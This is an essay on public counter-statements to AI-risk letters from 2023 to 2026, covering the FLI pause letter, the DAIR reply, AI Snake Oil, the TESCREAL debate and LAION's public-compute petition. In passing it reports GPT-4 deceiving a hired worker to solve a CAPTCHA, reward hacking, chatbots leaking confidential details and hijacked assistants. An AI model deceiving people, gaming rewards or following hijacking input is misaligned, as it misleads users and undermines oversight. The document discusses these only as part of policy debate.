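# Counter-statements to AI-risk letters from the openness and AI ethics camps, 2023 to 2026

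## The 2023 pause letter and the groups it divided

Since 2023, prominent scientists and executives have signed public letters warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Other researchers, companies and foundations have answered with counter-statements, which are signed public texts that reply to such a letter or to a bill based on the same concerns. Some of those who signed these replies work on AI ethics and argue that talk of catastrophe hides harms people already suffer. Others build or study openly published models and argue that the proposed remedies would close off research and concentrate power. The exchange began with a letter in March 2023 and continued through a fight over SB 1047, a California safety bill, and rival letters in 2026.

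### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The March 2023 letter came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then the leading AI model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to include all key actors and be verifiable. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

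FLI also proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". AI development in general could continue during the pause.

FLI also made requests that had no six-month time limit. It wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and watermarking to help people tell synthetic material from real. It also asked for auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

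Four questions came before these demands in the letter. The first two were about propaganda and job losses, which many researchers outside FLI already worked on. The last two were whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Most of the dispute that followed was about the last two.

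More than 1,100 people had signed by the first Tuesday night, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

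### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

FLI cited twelve works in a footnote to support its opening claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Several were standard books and papers on catastrophic risk, including one by FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the first work listed, came from a different tradition. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, which learn to predict strings of text, were becoming too big.

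"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first considers the environmental harm of large language models. It cites an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The paper asks whether it is fair that people in the Maldives or Sudan should bear the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

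Bender and colleagues also argued that a vast sample of the internet is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI assembled the training text for GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-4, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can skew the data further. Another dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which also removed writing by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much data as a team has the budget to document.

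"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) is best known for arguing that a language model, trained only on the form of language, produces likely sequences of words "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The danger, it argues, is that readers supply the meaning themselves. It cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after automatic translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. It also warns that extremists could cheaply fill recruitment boards with generated posts from fake members. Whether language models understand anything is still in dispute, and systems have changed a great deal since 2021, but the paper's points about cost, bias and documentation do not depend on the answer.

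Within days, four researchers whose work the letter cited voiced concern, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Tegmark answered that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This defence is weak for the paper by Bender and colleagues. The letter cited it for a sentence that credits machines with human-competitive intelligence, which the paper had warned readers not to infer from fluent text. FLI could fairly claim the paper's support for the narrower point that AI systems can do serious harm. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another of the cited researchers, had argued that AI already in use could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that it need not reach human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work was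 also cited, stood by the letter.

### Three camps

The AI-risk camp consists of people who organise or sign letters warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or extinction. In early 2023 they feared a race in which companies build systems that even their makers cannot understand or control. FLI thought the companies might welcome a pause but felt they could not stop alone. As evidence of danger, it cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons, and OpenAI's own account of GPT-4 tricking a hired worker into solving a CAPTCHA.

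Critics often tie this camp to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time. FLI did not use the word in the letter, and a person can fear losing control of AI within a decade without holding any view about the far future. The philosopher Mark Alfano, commenting on Daily Nous, mocked what he took to be an allusion to longtermism and wrote that the real risk of losing control came from the ultra-wealthy, including Musk.

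The AI ethics camp prioritises present harms such as discrimination, labour exploitation, data theft and concentrated power. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She and her co-authors also issued a joint reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that dismissed FLI's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. FLI replied in its FAQs that discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers were "deeply concerning", and that work on them did not exclude work on advanced systems. This answers the charge of indifference, but it is a weaker answer to Mitchell's complaint that the letter set the priorities for everyone else, since the letter's main demand concerned models that did not yet exist.

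The openness camp consists of researchers, companies and foundations that believe publishing models and methods makes AI safer and fairer. It worried about the proposed remedies because a pause could protect the firms already in front, and tracking computing power could become a way of deciding who may do research. Instead of a pause, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training datasets, petitioned for public compute (publicly funded computing capacity for researchers outside large companies). FLI wanted watermarking partly to "track model leaks", whereas the openness camp wants companies to make their models public.

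These are camps of opinion, and individuals cross between them. Emad Mostaque signed the pause letter while running Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion (Fortune, 2023), a model anyone could download. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, also signed. Mitchell worked at Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models.

In *Why They're Worried*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) examined why people had signed the letter. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Many of those who answered cared most about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, concerns close to those of the AI ethics camp. Very few mentioned the environment, which Bender and colleagues had put first. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist and lifelong supporter of open-source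 technology, said that he now found it "deeply uncomfortable" to consider whether such models should be open. The study was a course paper without peer review, and its sample is too small and self-selected to show what most signatories thought. It does show that signing the letter did not prove that someone belonged to the AI-risk camp.

### Open weights and open-source AI

Much of the later argument is about what developers publish. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that also requires publishing the code and information about the training data.

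When the pause letter appeared, there was no agreed definition of open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which has long decided which software licences count as open source, published version 1.0 of its definition in October 2024. *The Open Source AI Definition* requires a developer who wants the label for a model or its weights to also release the "data information" and code used to derive them. The Decoder reported that this information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models do not qualify. In slides on the definition, OSPO Alliance (2025) listed Mixtral and Granite as not qualifying either and gave Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI.

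Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI endorsed the definition, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. Other supporters of openness thought it too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Schneier (2024) argued that training data is what programs a neural network, so the data is the source code, and a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Initiative answers that developers cannot legally share some data in fields such as medicine, and it wants open-source AI to exist in those fields too. Schneier granted that it had a point but would have preferred a separate name for partly open models.

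Someone with only the weights can run a model and train it further, but cannot inspect what went into it or rebuild it from scratch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the pause letter, complained in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that companies releasing weights benefit from open source's good reputation while offering few of its advantages. When people in 2023 defended "open source" AI, they often meant only models with open weights.

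### What a drafter can ask for

Anyone drafting a letter like FLI's has to choose how much to demand. More people will sign a letter with minimal wording and no specific policy demand. A specific demand makes clear what the signatories want governments and companies to do, but it also gives opponents something to attack.

FLI's letter made specific proposals, and critics attacked the details. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI answered in its FAQs that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but the letter gave no number. A commenter on Daily Nous thought the governance programme would take six years, not six months. Another, Andrew Sepielli, worried that conscientious developers would stop while careless ones caught up; FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch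 up. Bernoff went through the letter line by line in *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic* and asked how anyone would restrain "a thousand curious developers" once a powerful model could run on a few rented servers.

Bernoff, a business writer, was harshest about the vaguest passage, where FLI asked for AI research to become more accurate, safe, transparent, trustworthy and loyal. He called it "outrageously meaningless". He thought the detailed list of governance measures was the most useful part of the letter. Drafters who cut every contestable demand therefore risk being criticized for saying nothing.

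A specific demand does not always deter people from signing, either. Hardly any of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from had signed because they hoped for an actual six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he wanted technology leaders to say publicly that AI was too important to leave to the market. Signatories like Vardi treat the demand as a way to get attention. This helps the organisers collect names but makes those names weaker evidence of support for the demand.

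### Evidence that critics changed a text

Drafters of later letters and bills could adjust their wording after each round of criticism. A concession is wording or a limit in a later risk statement or bill that meets an objection critics had made. A concession alone does not show who caused it, and the evidence about the cause falls into three grades.

The best evidence that critics influenced drafters is a statement from the drafters saying so. FLI's FAQs are a modest example. The institute says it prepared them in response to questions and discussion in the media and elsewhere, but it names no particular critic. Such statements are not conclusive, because drafters may credit an opponent out of flattery or because they need that opponent as an ally.

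Dated drafts and amendments can prove that a clause changed after critics objected to it, but not why, since a company and a university may press for the same amendment in the same week. They can also show that a text did not change. The text of the pause letter in FLI's PDF of 5 May matches the one Daily Nous reprinted at the start, with a pointer to the FAQs below it. If FLI conceded anything to its critics that spring, it did so outside the letter.

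Similar wording is the weakest evidence of influence. Bender and colleagues asked in 2021 whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that others could detect it, and two years later FLI demanded watermarking in a letter that cited their paper. But FLI cited the paper in support of a different sentence, and Bender and colleagues were themselves citing earlier work on watermarking. Without a statement from a drafter or a revised draft, the similarity shows only that both groups wanted watermarking.

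## The reply by the Stochastic Parrots authors

Mitchell and her co-authors published their reply on 31 March 2023, three days after FLI published the pause letter. Mitchell wrote it with the linguists Emily M. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, released it. The four began by claiming that harms from "so-called AI" exist now and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

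### Harms the letter left out

Bender and her co-authors agreed with a number of FLI's recommendations, such as systems for watermarking synthetic media and recording its origin. They noted that they had proposed these in 2021, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such measures.

They then listed three ongoing harms and wrote that the letter addressed none of them:

1. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a handful of firms.
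2. Synthetic media is spreading fast, which reproduces existing oppression and damages the supply of reliable information.
3. Power is concentrating in the hands of a few people, which makes social inequality worse.

The accusation is fair for exploitation and data theft. FLI asked about machines taking people's jobs but did not mention the people who label data and filter violent text for AI companies, or the artists whose work those companies use without permission. The accusation is too strong for synthetic media, since FLI's first question was about propaganda and the four had just praised its watermarking proposal. On concentrated power, FLI wrote that society must not leave decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", a line the four quoted and agreed with, but none of its proposals dealt with the companies' market power.

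In its letter, FLI argued that society had already paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and a footnote gave eugenics as an example. In a footnote to the DAIR statement, the four objected that eugenics is "a very real and harmful practice" that began in the nineteenth century and continues today. FLI was citing eugenics as something society had been right to stop, but "potentially" is a poor word for a practice that has already had victims, and if the practice continues, it is also a poor example of a successful pause. FLI used a better precedent in its FAQs, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for doing them safely.

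### Digital minds and their builders

FLI had warned of "powerful digital minds". The four argued that such language exaggerates what automated systems can do and makes them sound like people. In their view, it leads readers to believe that a sentient being is behind the text, to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT too readily, and to blame the systems, although "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

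The four feared that talk of digital minds would lead people to argue about what machines might want while AI companies escaped scrutiny. A newspaper report that "the AI" slandered a politician would have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because it would leave out the company that chose the training data, tested the product and put it on sale.

This objection fits FLI poorly because FLI had called for liability when AI causes harm. A critic can also believe that companies do not understand the systems they are building and blame them more for that reason. Alan Winfield, the robot ethicist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that releasing such products for profit was "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through trial and reward), compared AI companies unfavourably with civil engineers, who do not put up a new kind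 of bridge and "let the public try it". The four have a stronger objection to the word "minds", which adds nothing to FLI's case for safety rules and may mislead the public about what a chatbot is.

### What the four asked for

Most of the demands were about disclosure. The four wanted people to always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and they wanted developers to be legally required to document and disclose the training data and architecture (network design) of their models. They also wanted the law to hold builders accountable for their products' output, so that companies rather than users are responsible for making the tools safe.

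FLI had objected to leaving decisions about AI to technology executives. The four added that academics enjoying an "AI summer" should not make them either, because Silicon Valley pays for much of their work. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

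They did not endorse a pause. They argued that FLI treated the race towards larger models as inevitable and questioned only its speed, when companies had chosen that race for profit and regulation could change their choices. They also rejected FLI's hope that a pause would give society time to "adapt", arguing that machines should be made to suit people instead.

The statement gives little detail on how its proposals would work. The four named no regulator, did not say whether companies should disclose training data to the public or only to officials, and did not explain how gig workers would take part in decisions. FLI's programme was more concrete, which partly explains why its details drew more criticism. The demand for disclosure still has the clearest practical consequence. A company that fears misuse has a reason to keep its methods secret, and a rule like the one the four wanted would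 make it disclose them anyway.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's reply

Two days before the DAIR statement, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and the effect on labour were among the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case FLI had chosen a speculative version of the problem and ignored one that was already hurting people.

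| Subject | Risk they called speculative | Harm they put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Malicious users flood the internet with machine-written propaganda | People rely on tools that make factual mistakes; CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with one |
| Labour | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies use artists' work without credit or payment, and workers earn under $2 an hour filtering toxic text |
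| Safety | Nonhuman minds replace people or take control of civilisation | Users extract confidential details from chatbots, and attackers could hijack AI assistants connected to other software |

They gave reasons for each swap. They argued that getting people to see propaganda is harder than writing it, and that openly available models good enough to write it had been around for some time without any prominent campaign. On jobs, they thought FLI had taken OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 at face value, even though a high score on an exam designed for humans is weak evidence of how useful a model is at work. They called this "criti-hype", criticism of a technology that repeats its makers' exaggerations and so helps to advertise it. The security problems did not depend on any advance in AI, since existing models already had them.

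In their AI Snake Oil post, Kapoor and Narayanan criticized the proposed pause more strongly than the DAIR statement had. They thought FLI was treating AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which governments can contain because they are expensive and require rare expertise. Language models cost far less, and the knowledge was already widespread. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, comparable to GPT-3, took up four gigabytes and ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They also argued that a pause would do nothing for people harmed by products already on the market. They proposed treating AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool, and suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

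Kapoor and Narayanan also feared that warnings about catastrophe would lead companies to lock down their models, which would stop academics from finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI had already given the danger of propaganda as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. Their concern about locked-down models put Kapoor and Narayanan close to the openness camp, while their list of present harms was similar to Gebru's and Bender's.

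They were less dismissive of long-term concerns than the title of their post suggests. They recognised "the need to think about the long-term impact of AI" but objected that such worries had drawn resources away from more pressing ones. Techdirt quoted Narayanan calling FLI's questions "nonsense", but also quoted his tweet calling them "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, likewise said that the letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

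### Which claims depend on AI being weak

Some of these arguments hold only if AI falls well short of human ability. If it does, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was exaggerating, and "imaginary" is a fair word for the systems it feared. FLI acknowledged in its FAQs that it was assuming the opposite, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would rival the best humans at almost any task, was possible and closer than many had expected. It added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

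Progress by 2026 has undercut the premise that AI is weak. Unlike GPT-4, the leading systems can now carry out long programming tasks with little help and solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that connecting models to other software would bring new uses and new security risks, but the models themselves also improved far more than the charge of hype implied. Supposed weakness is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss catastrophic risk. Higher capability does not by itself prove that FLI was right about catastrophe, and it is not evidence of sentience, so the warning against seeing a mind behind fluent text still applies.

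Kapoor and Narayanan have since offered such a reason. They describe AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They say this is "not to understate its impact", and they reject both utopian and dystopian predictions for treating AI as something like a separate species. This position is better than the charge of hype because a large effect on the world would not refute it.

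The complaints about labour and data do not depend on AI being weak. A better model does nothing for a worker who filters abusive text for less than $2 an hour, or for an artist whose pictures were used to build it without payment. Other parts of the case get stronger as AI becomes more capable. Better synthetic media is harder to detect, a company that owns a more powerful system has more power over everyone else, and accountability matters more when a system acts with less supervision. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a later statement of the case, adds wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. A person can want the law to deal with all of these and also fear extinction.

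The charge of distraction is harder to classify. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) restates it and two other common arguments as explicit premises and conclusions in order to test them. One version of the charge assumes that the catastrophic risk is negligible, and so depends on a view of what AI can do. Another assumes only that public attention is limited and that warnings of catastrophe divert it from other harms. Researchers later tested this claim about audiences by experiment. Even if it were true, someone who thought the risk of catastrophe was high could reasonably accept that diversion.

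### FLI and the people who signed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first published its FAQs on the same day as the DAIR statement, so its answers may have been aimed at earlier critics. On hype, FLI said that existing systems were already "human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks" and that this was important in itself. On present harms, it pointed to policies it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act, a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. The last of these is also a measure against hype. FLI's list of harms did not mention artists or the taking of data, so it only partly answered the DAIR statement's first complaint. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

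The list of signatures was a poor guide to what people believed and, at first, to who had signed. Before FLI began to verify names, someone added Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, PC Gamer reported. The interviews by Struckman and Kupiec are more informative about the real signatories. The two students wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory from their own university, where they expected more replies. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives. We can learn little from the sample about people who shared the letter's caution but refused to sign.

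A large majority of respondents did not, as one put it, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but signed because he expected the letter to have public impact. Some signatories raised concerns much like those of the four Stochastic Parrots authors. Winfield was angry that content moderators in poorer countries look at traumatic material for a tiny fraction of a Meta salary and get no psychological support. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want the whole world to use an AI shaped by one privileged young man at a top university. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states.

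Others worried about both present and catastrophic harm. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared that criminals would clone voices to fake kidnappings and that AI could help someone make a substance capable of killing many people. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was most concerned with extinction and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. None of the signatories thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how strict regulation should be.

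The four had written that they were "dismayed" by the number of computing professionals who signed. These interviews suggest that some of them were natural allies who had signed because of problems the four also cared about. The interviews offer less support for the letter itself. Winfield's anger about content moderators does not appear in FLI's demands, and a critic who read only the letter could not have known about it.

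### Longtermism and the TESCREAL paper

The DAIR statement called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. It linked FLI to a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres developed this charge in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, which is about seven overlapping movements they call the TESCREAL bundle:

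- **Transhumanism** favours using technology to enhance human beings.
- **Extropianism** looks forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
- **Singularitarianism** expects people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism** is close to extropianism.
- **Rationalism** is a community devoted to better reasoning, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- **Effective altruism** tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.
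- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to the far future.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say that the eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and ableism, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

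The abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, also contains an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application because they know what it is supposed to do, but they cannot properly test AGI for safety because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps someone make a weapon, but they cannot cover every use. The argument is a serious objection to building such systems, and many people in the AI-risk camp would agree with it.

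The eugenics argument is more vulnerable because it relies on motive and ancestry, and an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but describes how later researchers turned their concerns into technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. Engineers can check for this regardless of Bostrom's views on posthumans.

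Gebru and Torres could answer that they set out to explain why people want AGI, and that motives belong in that explanation. Globaia notes in a summary of their paper that many people who work on AI are unaware of being close to these ideologies, and that the claim is about what drives the race. Read this way, the history may help someone decide whether to trust an organisation's priorities, but it cannot show that the organisation is wrong about a danger.

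The fullest reply in defence of the movements is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the label is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will decide much of the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. But Brennan objects to treating everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as a believer in all of them, since many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

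Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes AI could cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who does not will worry more about climate change, regardless of their views on people in the distant future. This is a strong point against the DAIR statement's use of longtermism, since a threat within 30 years would kill people alive today. Brennan is less convincing at the end of the essay, when attributing Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress", which is also an argument from motive. The essay mostly addresses Torres's own articles, so it leaves much of the joint paper unanswered, including the point about testing.

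Critics also pointed to a financial motive. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", and PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that the campaign was not aimed at any one company. Donations are a reason to read an organisation's claims carefully, but Mitchell's claims call for the same care because her employer, Hugging Face, had a commercial interest in openly published models.

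The TESCREAL argument was still in use in 2026, when *Whose Safety?* drew on it to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to protect does not include Black and other marginalised people. The paper adds that the field's way of weighing catastrophic harms has shaped the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Readers can test that last claim by checking which harms the frameworks cover, without first settling the history of eugenics.

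## LAION's petition for public computing instead of a pause

On 29 March 2023, the day Kapoor and Narayanan published their post, the German non-profit LAION answered FLI by asking for more AI research. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called on the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to pay for a supercomputing centre that would train open models. LAION had standing to make this request because developers had used its datasets to train Stable Diffusion. It also stood to benefit, since its members were the kind of researchers who would use the centre.

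### A CERN for open models

LAION modelled its proposal on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost of machines too expensive for any one of them. The AI centre would have at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing for AI models. Hahn reported in *Open-source AI* that JUWELS, Germany's largest scientific supercomputer, had about 4,000. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run the centre, and democratically elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

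The centre would train models like GPT-4 on text, images, sound and program code, publish them, and let researchers see the training data. Christoph Schuhmann, a Hamburg computer science teacher who co-founded LAION, and his colleagues argued that people who can only send queries to a company's model cannot find out what it has learned or how it works. The Stochastic Parrots statement made the same complaint but called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data. LAION wanted governments to build models that were open from the start, which small companies and public bodies could adapt while keeping control of their own data. Schuhmann told Hahn that it would be dangerous for the world to depend on a few companies' closed products.

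The plan also included safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for biological research. Leading experts would do high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions, develop countermeasures against any AI that scientists broadly agreed would harm society, and publish their results. In biology, the security level depends on how dangerous the organism is, and the precautions are meant to keep it from escaping. LAION proposed no similar rule for models. It promised both open models and secure laboratories but did not say who would decide that a model was too dangerous to publish. This is a serious gap because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

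LAION shared the AI ethics camp's fear of concentrated power, but its petition did not mention the workers who filter training data or the artists whose pictures end up in it. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* noted complaints that LAION's own image dataset sometimes linked to copyrighted or private material.

### "In the dark"

Schuhmann and colleagues called the proposed slowdown "understandable but untenable". They argued that it would damage both safety and progress, because companies and states would go on developing AI "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to check advanced systems for danger. The version that people signed, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), was harsher. It called the slowdown "misguided", warned of "potentially malicious" developers, and named Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as monopolists.

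This is a good argument against a pause that binds only public research, but FLI had asked for one that included all key actors and that outsiders could verify. If such a pause held, nobody would be training stronger models in secret, so LAION's objection depends on the pause failing. In an interview with Smith (2023), *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, Schuhmann called legislating a slowdown "a lost battle" and said he expected companies such as OpenAI to continue their research even if they could not release the results.

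He may have been right about research in general, but the training runs FLI wanted to stop needed very large computers. LAION itself complained that only a handful of corporations had them. Those few companies are easier to inspect than thousands of small laboratories. Open models as strong as GPT-4 would have made later restrictions harder to enforce, because anyone could have developed the models further.

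The prediction about public researchers is weaker still. Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific director and head of a research group at the Jülich centre that houses JUWELS, told Hahn that even the largest public machines were too small compared with those of the industrial laboratories. A pause on training models stronger than GPT-4 would therefore have stopped little university work, and universities could have gone on studying existing models. They could not examine GPT-4 properly because OpenAI refused to publish its size, architecture or training data. LAION was right that a pause would not fix this, but governments could have ordered a pause and started building a public computer at the same time, as long as nobody used it to train a stronger model before the pause ended.

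According to Hahn, LAION wanted open replicas of models as powerful as GPT-4 "as quickly as possible". Schuhmann thought that published work on similar models already revealed enough to build one, although Jitsev called some of the guesses about GPT-4's design speculation. The plan carried a real risk of speeding up the AI race. An open replica would give every company and state behind the leaders a strong starting point, and the leaders would then have a reason to move faster to stay ahead. LAION also wanted the centre to make progress on large-scale AI, which would push the frontier forward in a way that only copying existing models would not. However, a free alternative might make winning the race less profitable. A commenter on the petition page objected that developers should first make sure the goals of highly capable AI matched human values.

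Schuhmann accepted that some people would misuse open models. He compared AI to a magic wand that most people would use to protect one another, and said that computer viruses had not overwhelmed the internet because most users wanted it to be safe. The comparison works for harms that defenders can repair, but is less reassuring about a biological weapon, which one person could use to kill many people before anyone responded. The letters of 2024 treated this dispute as a question of marginal risk, the extra danger a released model adds to what existing tools allow.

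### Ng and LeCun against a pause

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun of Meta also opposed the pause. They explained why on 7 April at an online event, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*.

LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research, according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He said drugs, cars and aircraft have to meet safety rules before the public can use them, but stopping research only reduces the knowledge available to make a technology safer. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, which he blamed for the empire's decline as a centre of science.

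LeCun also said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research. This brings him closer to FLI than he seemed to think, since FLI wanted to pause only the training of GPT-4's successors and let other AI research continue. They still disagreed about when to act. FLI wanted safety rules before training began, while LeCun would have companies try a product on a small scale and withdraw it if it did real harm, as happened with early cars. His approach is reasonable if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from, which the AI-risk camp doubts.

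Ng's main objections were practical. He did not believe competing companies and countries would slow down voluntarily, and he thought a pause imposed by law would be "terrible innovation policy". He also objected that a delay would hurt people who would benefit from better AI in education and health care. He suggested more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research instead. FLI had also asked for auditing and safety funding, so much of Ng's alternative was compatible with its letter.

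Both men thought human-level AI was decades away. LeCun said trying to make it safe at that point was like designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is today, because engineers now have far more capable systems on which to test safety measures.

Ng also rejected the comparison with the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. He argued that an engineered virus could escape and nobody could call it back, whereas a government can order a company to shut down its servers. That safeguard works for GPT-4, which runs on computers its makers control, but it would not have worked for the open-weight models LAION wanted to publish, because copies could be running on private machines in many countries.

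An audience member asked LeCun and Ng whether they worried that only a few companies could afford the most advanced models. LeCun answered "No", and Ng said he was a little concerned. They expected competition and smaller, cheaper models to spread the technology without public help. So opponents of the pause disagreed about whether the problem LAION wanted to solve was serious.

### Signatures and the letter to the European Parliament

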